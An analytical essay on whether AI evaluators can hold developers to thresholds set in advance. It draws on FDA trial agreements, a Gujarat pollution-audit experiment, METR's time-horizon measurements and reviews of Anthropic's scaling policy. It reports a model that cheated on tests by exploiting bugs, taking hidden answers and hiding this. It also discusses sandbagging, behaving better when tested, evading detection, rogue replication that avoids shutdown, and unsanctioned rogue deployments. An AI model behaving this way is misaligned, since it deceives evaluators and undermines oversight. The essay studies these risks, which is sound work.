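An agreement on a trial lasts only as long as its endpoint is accepted as evidence that the drug works. For more than two decades, FDA has accepted lower LDL, or "bad", cholesterol as a sign that a drug reduces heart disease, because many trials of statins have confirmed the link. FDA was therefore unlikely to have to rescind an agreement to measure LDL in a statin trial. Triglycerides had no comparable record, and neither do tests of dangerous abilities in AI models. An AI evaluator that agreed on a test years ahead would probably need to use its escape clause far more often than FDA has.

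The written record gave Amarin something definite to appeal against. It also meant that FDA had to say which evidence had changed its mind, and that outsiders could compare the dates of the three trials with the date of the agreement. But FDA decided the appeals itself. Amarin lost all of them, and no independent body ruled on whether FDA's explanation was good enough.

FDA's agreements are valuable to companies mainly because FDA controls which drugs may go on sale and for what uses. Doctors could already prescribe Vascepa to the second group, so FDA's control over it was incomplete, but Amarin still spent years contesting the loss of its agreement. An AI evaluator could sign a similar agreement before a developer trains a model, but the agreement would restrict only the evaluator unless the developer also agreed to hold back a model that failed.

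## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and who pays them

The EPA and FDA judged the evidence themselves, while the Indian state of Gujarat relied on private auditors to measure industrial pollution. The plants chose and paid these auditors. The legal limits were fixed, but an auditor could make a plant appear to comply by reporting a falsely low reading.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested what would happen if the auditors no longer depended on the plants. The four economists designed it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator.

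### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The High Court of Gujarat created the audit system in 1996 because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The board then decided on any penalty.

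On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. People in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, auditors must often have skipped some of the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them, but lost.

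### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, into a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
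- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

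The last change could make dishonesty expensive, because an auditor's rate applied to all its audits in the scheme. An auditor with ten audits would lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top rate to the bottom one, which is about seven times the average price of an ordinary audit and probably more than any single plant would pay for a favourable report.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced repeat measurements at ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at 408 of the plants.

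### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At ordinary plants, 73% of the readings auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in this range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements.

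Clustering under a limit doesn't prove fraud. Plants might clean up just enough to comply, or a friendly regulator might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. But in either case, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Even for a very clean plant, an auditor who didn't want to pay for sampling could write down a figure slightly below the limit, which looked plausible and attracted little attention.

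| | Ordinary plants, auditors | Ordinary plants, repeat measurements | Reformed plants, auditors | Reformed plants, repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All readings at 75–100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All readings within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The reform reduced this to about 5 points. Auditors at reformed plants still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit, so some false reporting continued.

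Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. The higher fee alone does not explain the result either, because it was about 21,000 rupees above the ordinary price, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs.

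### How the plants responded

Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the ordinary ones, mostly because their waste water became cleaner. The change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, puts the overall cut at 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty ordinary plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although other samples from those plants suggest that the readings were real.

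The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties help explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear even from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

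Gujarat's limits were therefore weaker in practice than as written, because auditors made the test easier to pass and the board softened the consequences of failing it. The reform fixed only the test, and plants responded to the limit as the board enforced it. Accurate AI evaluations might likewise change a developer's behaviour only when the developer or a regulator would act on the results.

About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, some because they claimed the requirement didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the ordinary system, the plants that stayed out included especially dirty ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate reading. Even a perfect audit would therefore have missed some of the worst cases.

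### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package. Every reformed plant got all four, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed, including the change in who paid the auditor.

There is weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and rechecks. Reported pollution at reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Ordinary plants showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its introduction, and something else may have changed at the reformed plants that year. There are also tentative signs that after the colleges rechecked an auditor's work at one ordinary plant, the auditor reported more accurately at others.

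Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat measurements. If nobody checked the readings, auditors could accept a higher fee and keep making up numbers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. These arguments are persuasive, but the experiment did not test them.

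Credit ratings offer more direct evidence about the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies. Companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This would be expected if payment influences judgement, though companies were not randomly assigned to agencies.

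Reputation had some effect in Gujarat even before the reform. In related work, the economists found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this evidently was not enough to keep most auditors honest.

### More inspections were not enough

The economists also tested an alternative, which was for the board to send its own inspectors more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They attribute the weak result to poor targeting, and estimate that inspections the board chose led to three times more pollution reduction than random ones.

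Random assignment helped in the audit experiment, where it stopped plants from choosing their auditors, but hurt in the inspection experiment, where it stopped the board from using what it knew about which plants were worst. In Amador and colleagues' model, too, leaving a better-informed decision-maker some discretion is useful because it lets them act on what they know. For AI, these findings would mean keeping the developer out of the choice of evaluator but letting the evaluator decide which models and dangers to examine most closely.

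### Whether the effect lasted

The experiment followed auditors for two years, and the final pollution survey came only about six months later. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might weaken over time, for example if the colleges that repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

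Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the assignment, and plants pay a fixed charge. J-PAL describes these arrangements but doesn't say whether repeat measurements and pay for accuracy continued, or how accurate the audits became. If auditors no longer expect anyone to check their readings, the state may have kept the parts of the reform that are easy to automate but weakened auditors' incentive to report truthfully.

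The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued audit rules for all of India. They require random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project they audit. But they leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors accept audits assigned by the company running the project. The rules also put a new agency in charge of monitoring auditors but do not list repeat measurements among its duties.

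Better audits also need an authority that can act on them. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the board in Bihar, told the outlet that the boards themselves would have to act on the violations auditors found.

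### Where there is no simple measurement

An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for fees or repeat business has much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to apply to AI evaluation. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same points and with the same technology. Pollution varies from day to day, but a consistent gap between the two sets of figures over many readings was evidence of false reporting.

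Honest AI evaluators can disagree by much more. If one team fails to get dangerous advice from a model and another succeeds, the second may have had more time or better ideas. Paying evaluators to match each other could push them towards standard questions and away from searching for unexpected dangers. A second team could usefully repeat a fixed test on the same version of a model, but its results would be much weaker evidence of whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

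Clustering is also harder to detect in AI. The Gujarat study had hundreds of paired readings, while only a few frontier models come out each year. A single result just below a capability threshold could be either manipulated or accurate.

Random assignment requires a supply of qualified and roughly interchangeable auditors. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants. Far fewer organisations are qualified to evaluate AI, and they often specialise in different dangers. An evaluator may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might last longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would help evaluators learn a developer's systems but would also give them more time to grow close to the developer.

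## METR's advance statements of what would count as dangerous

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on the plants for their fees, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access to their models and free computing. It has also said in advance which abilities would worry it, and has named a performance level it considered too low to be dangerous. These statements were not a pass threshold, because METR can't stop a release, but they show what can happen to a number that an evaluator names before seeing the results.

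### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them automatically. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve, which we can write as

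chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^k),

where a larger k means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. In November 2025 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.82, so the model should complete about 29% of eight-hour tasks and 16% of twenty-hour ones.

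The time horizon is a candidate for a numeric threshold because it puts models from different developers on one scale, and an outside evaluator can measure it without knowing how a developer trained the model. It has also grown fairly steadily, doubling about every seven months over the longer run and every four months more recently, so an evaluator can estimate when models will reach a given level and set the threshold well before then.

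The threshold would have to specify a success rate, because the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more than five times its 80% horizon. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50% level arbitrary and says it gives no information about reliable performance. A 99% horizon would address his objection, but METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

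It is also unclear how much the tasks reveal about danger. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR says its timings are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, since its testers start with little context. A task timed at twenty hours may therefore take an experienced employee much less time.

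### What METR said before the models arrived

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, with more access than OpenAI usually gave. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which METR's head, Beth Barnes, called "somewhat above-trend", according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was very unlikely to produce either of two abilities that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover:

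- AI research automation, where AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a rapid rise in AI capability;
- rogue replication, where an AI system can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of humans, and can avoid being shut down.

Besides measuring GPT-5's time horizon, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR warned in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

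Three months later, in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR related these dangers to a model's time horizon. It estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had grown, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had had a similar model in-house for some time, and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecasts. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other methods of calculation would give an upper bound below 20 hours, which it described as "still below what we consider necessary for a model to pose catastrophic risks" through the two routes.

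METR gave several reasons. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. Someone also has to check the model's work. If reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes 10% as long as writing it by hand, the programmer can become at most ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. At 20%, the limit is five times. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision.

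METR also expected models to do worse in practice than on its tests. Earlier models that could solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In an early 2025 study, experienced open-source programmers had gained little or nothing from AI, even on short tasks. Rogue replication would be harder still, because people would be trying to detect and stop the model.

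This left a wide safety margin. Twenty hours was more than seven times the measured horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR thought even that level was too low to be dangerous. But the margin depended partly on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the model's abilities and had shared any techniques known to greatly improve the model's performance. METR accepted these assurances without verifying them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published report.

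The 20-hour figure was a lower limit for danger, so a model measured at 12 hours should not cause alarm about the two routes. The figure did not settle what METR would conclude about a model measured at 30 hours. METR also limited its forecast to six months and to OpenAI's models, and assumed no sudden break in the trend.

### When the measurements reached that range

Anthropic's models reached this range within months. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. By early March she thought her forecasts looked much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the model was near the limit of what the test could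 measure and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

To measure the limits of a model's abilities, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR could not say with any precision how much further the model's abilities went. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

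METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours because measurements there were "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage". It could still have recognised a much more capable model, but it couldn't have said whether a model had reached 20 hours.

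Signs of this problem had appeared in November. METR had estimated how long a horizon its tasks could measure by imagining a model that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This composite scored about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without some tasks that seemed broken. METR meant these figures as a lower bound on the range of its test, though it also thought they were biased upwards. When it named 20 hours, it had not shown that it could measure a horizon that long.

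The table compares METR's results with the 20-hour figure.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range | Under 20 hours by the main estimate? | Under 20 hours at the top of the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2h 42m | 1h 15m to 5h 50m | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16h | 8.5h to 55h | Unclear | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no reliable estimate | 11.3h to over 270h | No estimate to compare | No |

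The ranges for the first three models are 95% confidence intervals, but the range for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from scoring the same test in different ways.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test software, extracted hidden answers and tried to conceal this. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts, and considered none of the estimates reliable.

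METR usually counts an attempt that succeeds by cheating as a failure. This underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting the attempt as a success overestimates a model that could only cheat. The choice had made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes when cheating counted as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest estimate was below 20 hours and the highest was above it, at least 24 times the lowest.

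If 20 hours had been a pass threshold, the choice of scoring rule would have decided the result. An evaluator that chose the rule after seeing both figures could pass or fail the model without changing the threshold, and could reasonably defend either decision. METR's usual rule predates this model, which gives some protection, but METR adopted it when cheating affected results much less.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far above the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It trusted none of the time horizons, so it must have based this conclusion on other evidence. In effect, METR set aside the 20-hour comparison and assessed the abilities that the 20-hour figure was meant to indicate.

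The cheating was obvious, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that more serious misbehaviour would also be detected. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible but hard to turn into a threshold, because fewer incidents could mean either a safer model or a more deceptive one.

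There is little sign that METR set the number aside to please a developer. It had no fee at stake and had published the limits of its test in May, before it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol. But it is much harder for outsiders to check a judgement based on many kinds of evidence than to compare a result with 20 hours.

METR's wider risk assessments also moved beyond the time horizon. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This danger is different from the two that METR had assessed against a time horizon of 20 hours. The evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had deliberately left out most of the question of AI sabotage inside a developer, partly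 because METR found it hard to decide what to include.

### Corrections that change past results

METR also revised the scale twice in early 2026. In January it introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The new figures were generally within the old margins of error, but they make the November statement harder to apply. Converting 20 hours to the new scale gives about 22 hours if we use the change for Opus 4.5, and 31 if we use the change for GPT-5. The worst-case forecast of 13 hours 25 minutes becomes 15 to 21 hours, so we can't be certain that Mythos Preview exceeded it.

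On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model behind the curve. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, according to METR (2026). A 20% cut would lower a 24-hour measurement to 19.2 hours. If 20 hours had been a binding threshold, the developer might already have delayed a launch because of the mistake.

An evaluator under pressure would also welcome finding a mistake whose correction mainly lowered the newest models' scores. Outsiders can tell whether such a correction is justified only if they can repeat the calculation, and METR publishes its analysis code and data. EPA's 1972 factors for wear similarly affected whether a car seemed to pass, and carmakers could challenge them in court.

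### The November 2026 update

METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues examined how far public models could speed up AI research and found the models' abilities harder to measure than before (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

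Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These tests come closer to what METR said it feared in 2025, since a researcher who has to choose every experiment and check every result is unlikely to become ten times faster. METR can also now look for the speed-up more directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America.

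A fixed threshold is harder to use with longer and more open-ended tasks. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task is expensive, so evaluators have to estimate more of the human completion times instead of measuring them, and an error in those estimates shifts the whole scale. Open-ended work also needs human judges. Suppose METR had said it would be alarmed once its staff found 10% of AI-designed evaluations useful. The same staff would apply the threshold and decide what "useful" means, and their standards might rise as they got used to better work.

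In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even the 2026 measurements overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, where the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's results would predict. In 2025, METR had counted on a gap between test performance and real research ability as part of its safety margin. If that gap is widening, a threshold based on test performance would cause more and more false alarms, and developers would have a reasonable case for raising the threshold.

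### Making a numeric threshold hold

An evaluator could have dealt with several of these problems by announcing in advance that any result beyond the reliable range of its test would count as crossing the threshold until it had built harder tasks. Mythos Preview would then have crossed a 20-hour threshold, perhaps wrongly, but its developer would have had a good reason to help pay for better tests. If an unclear result counts as a pass, the developer has a reason to leave the test as it is.

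The evaluator could also say beforehand which end of the confidence interval it will use. For a dangerous ability, the cautious choice is the upper end, which would have put Opus 4.6 above the threshold as well. The evaluator could also promise to count cheating as success, which gives the highest estimate. Developers would then want to stop their models from cheating, though they might only teach the models to hide it.

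Corrections are harder to plan for. An evaluator could define the threshold relative to an earlier model, for example as eight times GPT-5's horizon. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from the test in November 2025, the horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them stayed the same. But the new tasks of January 2026 reduced the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's by about 28%. An evaluator could instead keep the old test alongside the new one during a changeover and publish results from both, as long as the old test can still measure the newest models.

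According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies now compete for higher time horizons. Under a binding threshold, they would want a low score if a high one required expensive safeguards or delayed a launch. METR would then have to rely much more on a developer's assurance that it had not suppressed the model's abilities. A stronger test would also give the developer more reason to manipulate it, as in Cetemen and Dilmé's model.

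The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need to set a pass threshold in advance to fulfil its mission of informing governments. It can report what a model did, how far off the result might be and where the test stopped working, without certifying that the model is safe enough to release. It can then replace a test that no longer works without breaking a promise about what counts as a pass. The developer or the government still has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and may have to do so with a launch date already set.

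## Anthropic's scaling policy and the outside reviews of it

Unlike METR's 20-hour figure, which did not commit anyone to act, Anthropic's thresholds come with promises about what the company will do when a model crosses them. But Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. It has published these promises since 2023 in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and has rewritten them several times. Outsiders had a small part in the early versions. In 2026 METR reviewed the company's risk reports and then spent eleven weeks examining a single threshold, on how much AI speeds up AI research.

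### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed a low level of ability to act autonomously. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights from criminals and other non-state attackers, and it could not deploy the model if expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, showed a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic also promised to test for these abilities every three months and whenever the effective compute used in training (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold.

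Anthropic promised that if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up, whatever competitors did. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments and making its case in public. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company.

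Version 2.0, released in October 2024, made the thresholds more specific. A model would now cross the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would cross a second threshold, for research, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up the development of AI. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, and it would not train equally capable models until its security was good enough.

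Anthropic gave outsiders a role but no power to block a release. It promised to ask external experts for input on its assessments and to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures.

The new version also relaxed some requirements. Anthropic lengthened the interval between routine tests from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished one earlier set of tests three days late. More importantly, it changed the escape clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version had given the example of a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Under the 2024 version a careless competitor was enough, and Anthropic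 itself would judge how careless the competitor was.

### The weeks before ASL-3

In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds above the ones its models were approaching. It would introduce new security protections before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. It also split the research threshold in two, with separate requirements for models that could automate an entry-level researcher and models that could greatly accelerate AI development.

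On 14 May Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had activated that level. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

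Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Employees who work with the weights are among the people best placed to steal them. Anthropic presented the change as a refinement of which attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop. This argument has some merit, because the threshold concerned people with basic technical training, and a terrorist of that kind is unlikely to have recruited an Anthropic engineer. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2024. It did so only when the standard was about to apply, and it didn't offer another protection in exchange.

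Anthropic interpreted its capability threshold cautiously and, in the same month, relaxed one of the safeguards attached to it. An outsider who looked only at how Anthropic applied the threshold would have concluded that the policy was working well.

The safeguards also had a gap that changes in wording would not have revealed. They included classifiers, programs that block attempts to get help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced them. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. An evaluator that tested only the public version of Claude would have found the classifiers switched on.

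### Giving up the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided it into measures the company would take alone and stronger ones it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promised to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. It would delay development only if it had a significant lead over competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

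Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to more disclosure. It would publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and issue regular risk reports on its models. In some circumstances, outside experts would review a report with few or no redactions and publish their opinion.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests had turned out to be too weak to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company was left arguing over ambiguous results. Second, governments had not passed the regulation it had hoped for. Third, some safeguards at higher levels, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for a company to provide alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance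 to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors continued.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that he understood the change but found it a bad sign. He took it as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment causing alarm.

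Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was nearly as strong in 2023, when the company made the promise. A promise to pause unilaterally matters only if competitors keep going, which also makes it hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew the promise for that reason. Most of what it had learned since 2023 concerned governments and the cost of safeguards. Its point about ambiguous tests is better evidence that the old policy had a design flaw, though counting unclear results as crossing the threshold would have fixed that.

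The best defence of version 3.0 is that nobody gains from a promise that a company will break. If Anthropic would have carried on despite a promise to stop, governments at least know from the new wording not to count on it to stop. But the condition about a significant lead is hard for outsiders to check, because it depends on how good competitors' unreleased models are, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

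### METR's first reviews

Anthropic had practised for the new reports before it rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the report and the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was low, but worried that the model might behave better when it knew it was being tested, according to a summary by Pulse Augur.

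In the first report under version 3.0, which was wider in scope, Anthropic assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk, taking into account its models' abilities and its safeguards. METR reviewed the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

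Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the supplement included an internal review of the report, some results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from a staff survey on how useful the model was, with details of the follow-up. METR also had an unredacted copy of the earlier sabotage report.

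In May METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the case rested on the staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR's more basic objection to the argument was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research and had missed the possibility that AI might speed research up a great deal long before then. A company whose staff still make every important decision could already be advancing too fast for its safety work to keep up.

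METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Considering what has happened since release is sensible when assessing a model three months later, but a developer deciding whether to release one can't do that. If METR had given its opinion in February, it would have had less evidence to make up for the weakness of Anthropic's.

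Anthropic responded by revising the section. METR wrote a second review to cover the planned changes and expected the public report to match them in substance. It published both reviews and recommended the original, so that readers could still see what Anthropic had first submitted. Otherwise, a company could fix the problems its reviewer found and appear to have got everything right the first time.

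The review did not lead to a delay or withdrawal, and the policy did not require either. The review may have influenced what Anthropic measured. METR had asked for larger surveys and earlier indicators of AI progress, and by August Anthropic was addressing partial acceleration directly.

### Two years of progress in one

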